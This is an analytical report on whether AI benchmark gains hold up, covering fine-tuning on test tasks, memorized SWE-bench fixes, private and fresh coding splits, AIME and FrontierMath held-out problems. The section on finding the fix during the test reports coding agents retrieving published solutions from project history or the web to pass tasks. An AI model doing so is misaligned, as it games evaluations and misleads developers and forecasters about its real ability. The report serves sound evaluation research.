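Suppose the newer models were better at mathematics because their developers had found better text for pretraining. Fine-tuning on 600,000 solved problems would then teach the older models much of what they had missed, while the newer ones would have little left to learn. The lead would disappear, as it did in the experiment, even though it came from real progress and not from test preparation.

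This objection is weak for MMLU, which covers a wide range of academic subjects. The 30 million tokens of fine-tuning data came from other benchmarks and could not have taught the older models most of the facts that MMLU tests, so the models that caught up must have learned those facts earlier. The cloze results, which involved no fine-tuning, support the same conclusion.

The objection is more serious for GSM8K, which tests a skill that people and models can learn by working through examples. MetaMathQA consists of problems rewritten from the training questions of GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark. The shared practice in the GSM8K experiment therefore gave the models both training on the test task and data similar to the benchmark, and the result can't separate the effects of the two. It also can't show whether the newer models had learned from similar exercises or from better mathematical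 text in general.

Several other results bear on the objection:

- **Compute still mattered after the practice.** It explained the scores better than before, with R² rising from 0.94 to 0.99 on MMLU and from 0.90 to 0.96 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning did not simply bring every model to the same level, but it could still have erased differences in data quality between models with equal compute.
- **Ordinary text predicts the scores.** Zhang and colleagues measured how well base models predicted articles and posts from 2025, before any fine-tuning. The resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). The fine-tuned scores therefore reflect something the models had gained in pretraining. Much of that may again be the effect of compute.
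- **A method without training examples gives similar rankings.** *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* describes a way to adapt models to a task by reinforcement learning without task training data. It brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA into line about as well as fine-tuning did. This is the best evidence that unequal familiarity matters in mathematics too, since the models had no new worked solutions to learn from. But it concerns rankings and doesn't measure how much of the 19 points came from familiarity.
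- **Another way of grouping the models also produces a lead that disappears.** Models trained on both English and Chinese text led mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, until all of them had the same practice. The team regards this as a sign that the finding is robust. A procedure that wiped out every difference in training data would produce the same result, though.

The learning rate used in fine-tuning could also have favoured the older models. At the standard rate, several newer models, including Llama 3 8B and the Qwen 2 models, got worse at the benchmarks, so the team used a lower rate for them. It then checked MMLU again using the best of five learning rates for each newer model. θ rose only from −0.5 to 0.5 points, so the learning rate doesn't explain the MMLU result.

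### What the causal claim assumes

An appendix to the paper gives the assumptions the experiment needs to show that practice caused the lead. A newer training date can raise a score through practice on the test task or through any other improvement at the same compute. Fine-tuning is meant to equalize practice across models, which works only if a model that has had enough practice gains nothing from more. The experiment also depends on fine-tuning at the end having much the same effect as mixing task data into pretraining.

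Both assumptions are plausible. The older models could hardly have caught up if they had practiced far too little, and the classifier could barely distinguish fine-tuned older models from newer ones. Neither fact rules out that the practice taught the older models new skills.

Under these assumptions, practice accounts for 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K. The estimated direct effect of a newer date is −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9, 95% range about −2 to 1) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2, 95% range about −6 to 6). The paper is correct that it found no evidence of other improvements, but even if the assumptions hold, such improvements could account for up to about 6 points of the GSM8K lead.

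The study's choice of models also limits how far its conclusion extends. The newest model dates from June 2024. None has more than 70 billion parameters, the largest of the newer models has 20 billion, and all used less than 10²⁴ FLOPs in pretraining. The study includes no frontier models and none of the later reasoning models that work through a problem at length. It therefore can't explain why mathematics scores have continued to drift above the older trend since June 2024.

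### Do gains from practice count as ability?

Higher scores that come from training on the benchmark's task can still reflect a useful improvement. A company that wants a model to solve arithmetic word problems benefits if the model can solve more of them, even if the improvement came from such training. Most users also don't fine-tune the models they use, so it doesn't help them that an older model could have done as well after fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organizers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and it became a normal way to prepare.

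The same gains are misleading for someone who uses the score to predict performance on other tasks. The cloze results suggest that newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU because they were better at choosing among lettered options, not because they knew more. That skill helps on many benchmarks but in few other situations, so a forecaster who took the gain as a sign of greater knowledge might overestimate how well the models would answer open questions about medicine or law.

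The disagreement is therefore partly about how widely useful the practised skill is. The 19 points on GSM8K more plausibly reflect ability than the 7 on MMLU, because multi-step arithmetic is useful in itself. But the practice removed only a third of newer models' lead on MATH Level 5. Learning from word problems may carry over only partly to harder mathematics, or newer models may have improved at competition problems in other ways.

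A forecaster also needs to know whether the gain can happen again. In the team's equation, θ raises every newer model's score by the same amount and leaves the slope α unchanged. If practice saturates, as the causal argument assumes, developers can make this jump only once for each type of task. In that case, a forecaster who treated the 2023 and 2024 rise as a lasting increase in the gain from each unit of compute would have predicted too much progress on MMLU and GSM8K, unless developers found another source of gains.

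## Do the coding gains of frontier models hold up on fresh tasks?

Much of the coding gain holds up on fresh tasks. Between 2025 and 2026, the best score on a set of private programming tasks rose by about 34 points, nearly as much as on a public set of the same kind. But some of the newest models also do better on public tasks because they remember the published solutions or find them during the test. The best-known audit of what models remember doesn't estimate how many points this adds.

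### How SWE-bench Verified works

Until early 2026, the standard test of programming ability for frontier models was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real bug report or feature request on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The model gets the report or request and the project's code as it was before the fix. It then searches files, edits them and runs commands over many steps.

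The evaluator then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen, and the model has to pass both. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the model has fixed the bug. The other checks that everything else still works. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the bug is that a username can end with a line break, and the original fix changes the last symbol in two text patterns.

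The bug reports, fixes and tests in SWE-bench were on GitHub before the benchmark existed. Later releases of each project normally contain the fix, and the release notes may describe it. A developer that deleted every copy of SWE-bench from its training data would still train on answers if the data included a recent copy of Django. This makes contamination harder to define than for arithmetic problems, because a human expert on Django would also remember some of these changes.

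### What the models remembered

OpenAI, which released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped because models had trained on some of the solutions and many of the tests were faulty.

To look for memorized solutions, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt the chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, original fix and tests. It had 15 turns to elicit memorized details from the model being tested, and could vary the prompts or supply the opening words of the answer. One judge model graded how much information about the task the answers contained, and another checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't leaked the solution. All three tested models reproduced the original fix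 or details of the task text for at least some tasks.

OpenAI published one example per model, and they are not equally convincing:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the ID of the Django username task. It described the bug and reproduced the fix, including the line numbers. It could not have worked this out from an ID, so it must have trained on the fix or a copy of it.
- **GPT-5.2** received an ID and part of a description, and wrote the two new lines of the original fix exactly. However, it put them earlier in the function than the real fix does, where they would block some valid logins. A good programmer could also have guessed much of this fix from the description.
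- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. But these are lines that the fix deleted, so any model taking the test can read them in the project's old code. The example is good evidence that Claude had trained on Astropy's code, but weaker evidence that it knew the fix.

A model that can reproduce a fix when questioned also may not have used it to pass the test. The best evidence that memorization raised scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced a parameter with that name in about version 4.1.

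Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. If GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory and memory didn't help it elsewhere, exposure added 6.2 points to its score. The real figure could be lower, because the model may have guessed some of the missing requirements, or higher, because memory may also help with ordinary tasks. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model could reproduce or compare success rates on remembered and unfamiliar tasks. Its conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure is plausible but goes further than the published evidence.

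The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for calling the benchmark contaminated, since doing so casts doubt on rivals' scores. But the audit implicated OpenAI's own model as well.

### Faulty tests lower scores

OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, not 59.4% as The Decoder reports, although the tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may have faults too.

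In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three. A further 5.1% had other problems.

Strict tests and missing requirements lower scores, because solutions that match the task description can still fail. By themselves, they would make a model score below forecast. But they also make leaked information more useful, because even a model that programs well can fail these tasks without it.

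If all 82 tasks that OpenAI called faulty were impossible without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%. The best reported score in February 2026 was just below that, at 80.9%. By September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, an independent leaderboard, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. A model with that score fails only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82. The score alone doesn't show whether newer models are better at guessing what the tests require, remember the fixes, or find them during the test.

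### New tasks every month

SWE-rebench regularly collects new tasks from recent GitHub activity, because a model can't have memorized a fix that didn't exist when it finished training.

The table compares February 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified with scores from two rounds of SWE-rebench. The evaluators used the same setup for all the models within a column, but the setups differ between columns. The Verified scores come from gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), the January SWE-rebench scores from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* and AI-Radar, and the February SWE-rebench scores from AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. All are secondhand reports of the leaderboards.

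| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January (48 tasks) | SWE-rebench, February (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 43.8% | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 46.7% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 47.1% | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.8% | 37.9% | – |

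(GPT-5.2 used high reasoning effort on SWE-bench Verified and medium effort on SWE-rebench.)

Every model scored 22 to 36 points lower on the January tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. This drop is not clear evidence of contamination, because the four models with scores for both months scored 13 to 21 points higher in February, when the tasks were also new. Both the tasks and the setup had changed between the two months. According to AI Productivity, SWE-rebench had replaced its 80-step limit with a limit on the amount of text and had removed worked demonstrations from the prompt.

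Even an uncontaminated model scores lower on a different test if the tasks are harder, the descriptions are vaguer or the agent has less time, so a lower score is not evidence of contamination. As with GSM1k, better evidence would be a model whose score drops more than those of other models with similar scores on the public test.

MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, is the clearest candidate in the table for coding gains that don't hold up on fresh tasks. It was level with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but 12 points behind on the January tasks and 11 points behind on the February ones. GLM-5 is a less consistent case, trailing Opus 4.6 by 10 points in January but by less than 3 in February.

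These differences are hard to interpret because the monthly sets are small. With 48 tasks, each task is worth 2.1 points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. Wizwand lists standard errors of only 1 to 2 points for the January scores, but errors that small can only reflect variation between repeated runs on the same 48 tasks, not variation due to which tasks the evaluators collected.

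Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.2 points lower than Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but 7.9 points higher on the new tasks in January. This one comparison goes against the idea that newer models improve only on public tasks. A forecaster who looked only at the public benchmark would have missed this possible improvement.

### Public and private code in SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, collected some of the tasks for its benchmark SWE-bench Pro from code that isn't on the public internet. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks in three parts. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public split contains 731 tasks from open-source projects, and the private split contains 276 tasks from the code of 18 startups. Scale keeps the other 858, also from open-source projects, for later use.

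The open-source projects in SWE-bench Pro have licences such as the GPL, which place conditions on anyone who redistributes the code. Scale hoped this would discourage AI developers from training on them, but it was only partly effective. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it found some leaked solutions, though they were much rarer than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a whole fix word for word.

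When Scale introduced SWE-bench Pro in 2025, the best models scored about 23% on its public split, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Most of this drop is probably because the tasks are harder. The average solution in SWE-bench Pro changes 107 lines across four files, whereas the Django fixes that OpenAI quoted change two lines each.

The public and private splits are more comparable because both consist of long tasks of the same kind. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public split and 14.9% on the private one, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 17.8%. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, has copied Scale's private scores for newer models. The table includes only the four models that Scale ran with the same software on both splits. The margins are 95% ranges calculated from the ones Scale gives for each score.

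| Model | Public split | Private split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 points |

All four models did worse on private code, but nobody matched the private split's difficulty to the public split's, so it is not a fresh variant in the full sense. Startup code may have worse documentation or more unusual structure. Difficulty alone would not easily explain why GPT-5.4 lost 11 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which rose from last place to second. GPT-5.4 may have benefited more from public code, but these two models show the largest difference of the six possible pairs, and the margins of error are wide.

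The rise in scores over time is more informative for forecasting than the differences at any one time. The best private score rose about 34 points, from 17.8% in 2025 to 51.5% in 2026. In the same comparisons, the best public score rose about 38 points. Scale also changed its testing software and limits between those years, so better models don't account for all of either gain. But if memorized solutions had caused most of the public gain, the private score should have risen much less.

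Like any new test in the same format, the private split can't show whether gains come from practising that type of task. Practice material is easy to find. SWE-rebench provides more than 21,000 automatically collected tasks, and was published partly because developers lacked training data of this kind.

### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended the public split of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks are broken. It also reports that the pass rate of frontier models on this split rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026.

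The 57-point rise, from 23.3% to 80.3%, overstates how much the models improved. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale's first round of tests, and the highest score Scale has measured on this split is 61.5%. The 80.3% probably comes from a developer's own setup, which may give the agent better tools and more time.

In its audit, OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the split) as broken. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each suspicious task, classed 249 (34.1% of the split) as broken.

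The faults bias scores in different directions:

| Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that the description doesn't mention | Lower, because correct solutions fail |
| The description leaves out things that the tests check | Lower, because the model can't know what to do |
| The description points to the wrong behaviour | Lower, because following it leads to failure |
| Tests check too little | Higher, because incomplete solutions pass |

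The agents judged that tests that check too little were the main fault in 4.1% of the tasks in the split, while the engineers put the figure at 9.4%. The other faults were more common, so the broken tasks should have lowered scores overall.

That makes 80.3% a suspiciously high score. It means the model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 sound, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on tasks they considered broken. Tests that check too little can explain at most 69 of these. If the engineers were right about the rest, the model must have met requirements that the task descriptions omitted or contradicted.

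Scale has since released SWE-bench Pro V2, a corrected version with 642 public tasks. Models already score close to the maximum on it, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% according to Scale Labs, so it can no longer measure progress at the frontier. A private-split score would indicate how Claude Opus 5 does on unseen code, but Morph does not list one.

### Finding the fix during the test

An agent that can use the internet or read a project's full history can look up the published fix during the test. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured this effect for Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer. He ran SWE-bench Pro once in the usual way and once with the project's history emptied and internet access limited to a list of sites for installing software.

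Claude Opus 4.8 fell 14.1 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, with both restrictions in place, so the drop can't be attributed to losing internet access alone. Cursor has an interest in making rival models look worse, but its own Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* independently describes the same two ways for an agent to find existing fixes.

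Jain also had an AI model read the records of Opus 4.8's attempts. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving the fix instead of working it out. Those attempts covered about 55% of all the tasks, yet the score fell by only 14 points when restrictions blocked access to the fixes. If the restrictions affected only those tasks, Opus 4.8 could solve roughly three-quarters of them without retrieving the fix. The share of answers a model looks up therefore greatly overstates how much its score depends on looking them up.

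The effect on apparent progress can still be large. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the usual setup (91.2% versus 76.3%). Under the restrictions, it led by only 6.0 points (82.0% versus 76.1%), so about 60% of its lead disappeared. Part of the drop may be because the restrictions also block legitimate research, such as reading documentation. Jain's copies of the tasks still contained later project history, which SWE-bench has since removed. He also found that the size of the effect depends on the prompt.

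Looking up answers can raise scores above forecast, especially if newer models do it more than the older ones in the forecaster's comparison group. This is not targeted optimization, since the developer doesn't have to train for the benchmark. Looking up answers may also explain part of the difference between Scale's public and private splits, because fixes for the private code aren't published on the web.

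### Do newer models gain more where solutions are public?

Comparing gains avoids some of the problems caused by differences in difficulty. Turkel, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OpenGameEval*, using programming tasks in Roblox Studio, the software for building Roblox games. A typical task is to make every light in a school start switched on. The agents had eight tools for inspecting and changing the game, but none for searching the web.

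The team released 46 of the benchmark's 84 main tasks in October 2025 and has kept their solutions private. It released the other 38 with their solutions in April 2026. If newer models were benefiting from published solutions, they should have improved more on the April tasks than on the October ones.

For each pair of an older and a newer model from the same family, the team calculated

difference = (gain on tasks with private solutions) − (gain on tasks with public solutions).

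Suppose the older model solves 40% of the October tasks and 45% of the April tasks, and the newer one solves 46% and 53%. The gains are 6 and 8 points, so the difference is −2. A negative difference means that the newer model improved more on the tasks whose solutions were public. As with the Inflation Score, the subtraction cancels any difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks, as long as a real improvement in ability would raise both scores by about the same amount.

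Averaged within each family, the differences were:

| Model family | Difference |
|---|---|
| GPT | +2.9 points |
| Claude | +0.7 points |
| GLM | −1.6 points |
| Gemini | −5.8 points |
| Average of the four | −1.0 points (95% range −6.9 to +5.0) |

The range includes zero, so Turkel and colleagues found no consistent sign that newer models had gained more from public solutions. But with only four families, the data are also compatible with an average advantage of almost 7 points. An effect that large could matter a great deal, because newer models in the Claude, GPT and GLM families solved about 6 points more of the tasks overall.

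The timing also made an effect unlikely. The team ran the models between May and July 2026, when the April solutions had been public for only one to three months, and most of the models had probably finished pretraining before the solutions were published. The October tasks had been public for longer, though without their solutions, so any benefit from having seen their descriptions and tests would have shifted the difference in the opposite direction. Turkel and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't detect contamination that helped the older and newer models equally. Models trained well after April 2026 would provide a better test.

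## Do the mathematics and reasoning gains hold up on new and private tests?

The strongest models' gains mostly hold up on new and private tests. OpenAI's models have shown no significant drop on research-level problems that OpenAI couldn't see, and at least one recent model does almost as well on new competition problems as on the previous year's. The clearest contamination is in an older family of open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which can reproduce much of a popular mathematics benchmark from memory. But new and private tests usually keep the format and problem types of the old ones, so they can't rule out gains from training on those types.

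### Mathematics keeps rising above the curve

Zhang and colleagues at Harvard and Stanford fitted a curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. They check whether it holds for later models using coverage error, which is the percentage of those models that score at or below the curve, minus the expected 98%. If 60 of 1,000 later models beat the curve, 94% are at or below it and the error is −4 points. A negative error means that more than 2% of later models beat the curve.

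The curves met the 2-point margin on four of the six benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), but that margin is loose. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so the error can never be above +2, and an error of −2 means that twice as many models beat the curve as should. Each comparison also tested the curves only about three months ahead, so a slow drift could stay within the margin in every comparison and still add up over a year or two.

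The team then evaluated about 2,400 other open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The best of these generally scored below the curves fitted to the leaderboard models, except on MATH Level 5, where the top scores rose mainly among models with a lot of pretraining compute.

In a separate fit based on parameter count and release date, the 98th-percentile score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from the edges of the fitted curve. The gains are compatible with the finding about compute, since training a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text.

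Much of the gain in mathematics seems to come from post-training. On MATH Level 5, base models score far below the best post-trained models with the same compute, but on MMLU-Pro they score nearly as high.

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the final answer. Developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems without paying people to mark them, and the model may learn to plan a solution, notice a mistake or try another method. Automatic checking also makes mathematics benchmarks easy to target. Past competition problems are online with their answers, and researchers keep testing on the same few sets. A score above forecast could reflect better reasoning, preparation for the test or both.

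One model on the leaderboard, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, may be an example of a single developer targeting benchmarks. It scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why, but they point out that other developers usually reproduce an improvement that works broadly, whereas an isolated high score may come from leaked questions or overfitting. One such model hardly affects a curve at the 98th percentile, but the curve would rise if many developers targeted benchmarks.

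### Were AIME 2025 scores inflated after the exam?

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a yearly competition for US high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Evaluators usually combine a year's two papers into a set of 30 problems. Because the problems are new each year, a model that finished training before the exam can't have memorized them.

Zhang and colleagues used the date of the 2025 exam to look for contamination. If developers had trained on its problems, models released afterwards should do better on AIME 2025 than their scores on another mathematics test would predict. For the other test, the team used MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH that was public before any of the models came out. They fitted the equation

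logit(AIME 2025 score) = α + β · logit(MATH-500 score) + γN + ε, with logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where N is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025 and 0 for the others. A positive γ means that the later models did better on AIME 2025 than expected.

The researchers use logits because of the S-shaped scaling curve. If a score rises from 0% to 100% along such a curve, its logit is a straight line when plotted against log compute. If this is true of two benchmarks, their logits are also linearly related, so the researchers don't need to know how much compute each model used.

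Suppose earlier models that score 95% on MATH-500 typically score 50% on AIME 2025, which is odds of 1 to 1. If γ were 0.4, later models with the same MATH-500 score would have odds about 1.5 times as high (e^0.4), which corresponds to a score of about 60%.

With 90 models, the team's estimate of γ was positive but not significant (p = 0.15). If there were no real difference, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 15% of the time. This p-value also implies that the estimate was about 1.4 times its standard error, so the 95% confidence interval runs from somewhat below zero to more than twice the estimate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence of inflation, but that they can't rule out a modest amount.

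The test could miss inflation for several reasons, most importantly because MATH-500 scores may themselves be inflated. Suppose a later model scores 95% on MATH-500 but would have scored only 90% without leaked questions. The equation then predicts the AIME score of a model that reaches 95% without leaked questions. If leaked AIME problems raise the model's AIME score to that level, the score matches the prediction and the test misses the inflation. This is a problem only if MATH-500 inflation grew over time, since α and β can account for much of any inflation that all the models share.

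Training on competition problems in general would also go undetected, because it raises both scores. Even a positive γ would not have proved contamination, since reasoning training may help more on AIME problems than on the easier MATH-500 problems.

The choice of models weakens the test further. A model released in March 2025 had probably done most of its training before the exam, but the equation counts it as exposed. The test also includes only models whose MATH-500 scores fall within the range shared by earlier and later models, which excludes any later model that outscored every earlier one.

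Another problem is that the reasoning behind the equation assumes both scores depend on pretraining compute. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues report that frontier models' scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME did not rise with compute. The straight-line relationship could still hold if both scores depend on the same mathematical ability, but the scaling argument would no longer explain it.

### Qwen2.5 can recite MATH-500

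In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested directly for memorized questions by giving models the first 60% of each problem's text and counting how often the models completed the rest exactly. For comparison, they used the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models.

| Test | Number of problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
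|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (an easier US competition) | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math (university-level problems from 2022) | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In one case, the model received only the opening words of a question about how many whole numbers n above 1 meet some condition. It correctly supplied the condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question.

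These results are hard to explain unless MATH-500 was in Qwen2.5's training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 but none from 2025, even though both sets come from the same competition. The Minerva result shows that a benchmark can be public for years without a model memorizing it, so a forecaster can't infer contamination from a benchmark's age alone.

A model can sometimes complete the text of a problem it has never seen if the prompt includes most of it, because the last few words can be easy to guess. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 16.7% of them and Llama 3.1 8B completed 10.0%, although neither model could have seen them.

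Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems correctly after seeing only 60% of the text, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench. The model could have recalled the rest of each question and then solved it, so this result does not mean that memory added 50 points to its normal score.

### Why random rewards raised the score

Other researchers had reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random and so gave no information about which answers were right. Wu and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse.

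They attribute this to how the training algorithm limits changes in a token's probability. When the probability moves more than 20% from its old value, the algorithm on average pushes it back. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, so the pushes go both ways and roughly cancel out. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the pushes only go up. Random rewards therefore make the outputs a model was already very likely to produce even more likely, including any answers it has memorized.

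To test this explanation, the team wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, none of which Qwen2.5 could have seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained with correct rewards and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Training with random rewards was unstable and brought no reliable improvement.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination caused the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. That is plausible, but their comparison used long sums with decimals, which are very different from competition problems, and rewarded answers by how close they were instead of marking them right or wrong. A model can also be confident in an answer because it knows how to solve the problem. Testing random rewards on new competition problems would have been a closer comparison.

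Much of the apparent gain also came from learning to handle the prompt format, not from reasoning or memory. Qwen's base models scored far lower when the evaluator wrapped each question in the standard chat format. Reinforcement learning taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B to handle that format, which largely restored the score it could already reach without the format. A forecaster who compared only the scores before and after training would have mistaken this for an improvement in mathematics.

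The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024, but the team reports similar memorization in Qwen3, their successor. The study did not include frontier models, so it doesn't show how much of those models' progress came from leaked questions. Training with correct rewards did improve performance on arithmetic that could not have leaked. This may be the study's most useful result for forecasting, because it is evidence that reinforcement learning can bring real gains.

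### One year's exam against the next

A new AIME every year gives evaluators a fresh variant for free. Microsoft reports that its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 94.5% on AIME 2026. On a 30-problem exam, one problem is worth 3.3 points, so the drop of 2.5 points is less than one problem. (The scores are not whole numbers of problems, presumably because they are averages over several attempts.)

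The standard error of a difference between two such exams can reach 5 points at this level, and one year's problems may be harder than the next year's. The drop is therefore no evidence of inflation, but it is also only weak evidence against inflation, because a leak can add little to a score this high.

The result limits how much of the 97.0% could depend on memorized answers, provided the model finished training before the 2026 exam. If a large share of the 2025 score had come from recall, the 2026 score would have fallen much further.

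Comparing exam years is even less precise for weaker models. At a score of 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points, so a single model would have to drop by about 25 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. As with GSM1k, averaging over many models doesn't solve this.

A small drop also can't show whether a model has become good at mathematics or only at AIME, because training on decades of past papers would raise its score on the next exam in either case.

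### FrontierMath problems that OpenAI couldn't see

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, which says a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. It has a main set, Tiers 1–3, and a smaller set of exceptionally hard problems, Tier 4. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and, unlike other AI developers, has access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI withholds the rest from OpenAI, so it can compare how OpenAI's models do on the shared and withheld problems.

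OpenAI's access to FrontierMath's held-out problems differs by tier. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes a plan to give OpenAI the text of about 50 held-out problems from the main set, but not their solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI has neither the text nor the solutions of the held-out problems.

The table combines scores from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (GPT-5.4 Pro), *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* (GPT-5.2 Pro), and *FrontierMath Tier 4* (GPT-5 Pro). GPT-5 Pro's scores count problems it solved at least once in two runs.

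| Model | Set | OpenAI had the solutions | Held out from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 11% of 28 | 25% of 20 |

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points lower on the held-out problems. One would expect such a gap if OpenAI had trained on the solutions, but the standard error is 7.5 points, so the 95% range for the gap runs from about −5 to 25 points. Epoch AI says the difference is not statistically significant, but the range is also too wide to rule out considerable inflation.

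On Tier 4, by contrast, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. These results are not independent, since the models attempted the same 48 problems. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap at least as large as GPT-5.4 Pro's, in either direction, would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the held-out problems happen to be easier for AI models.

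If the held-out problems are much easier, that difference in difficulty could mask some inflation in the scores on the others. Scores from other developers' models would help test this, because those developers had access to neither group. If their models did better on the held-out problems by the same margin as OpenAI's, that would suggest OpenAI's access made no difference.

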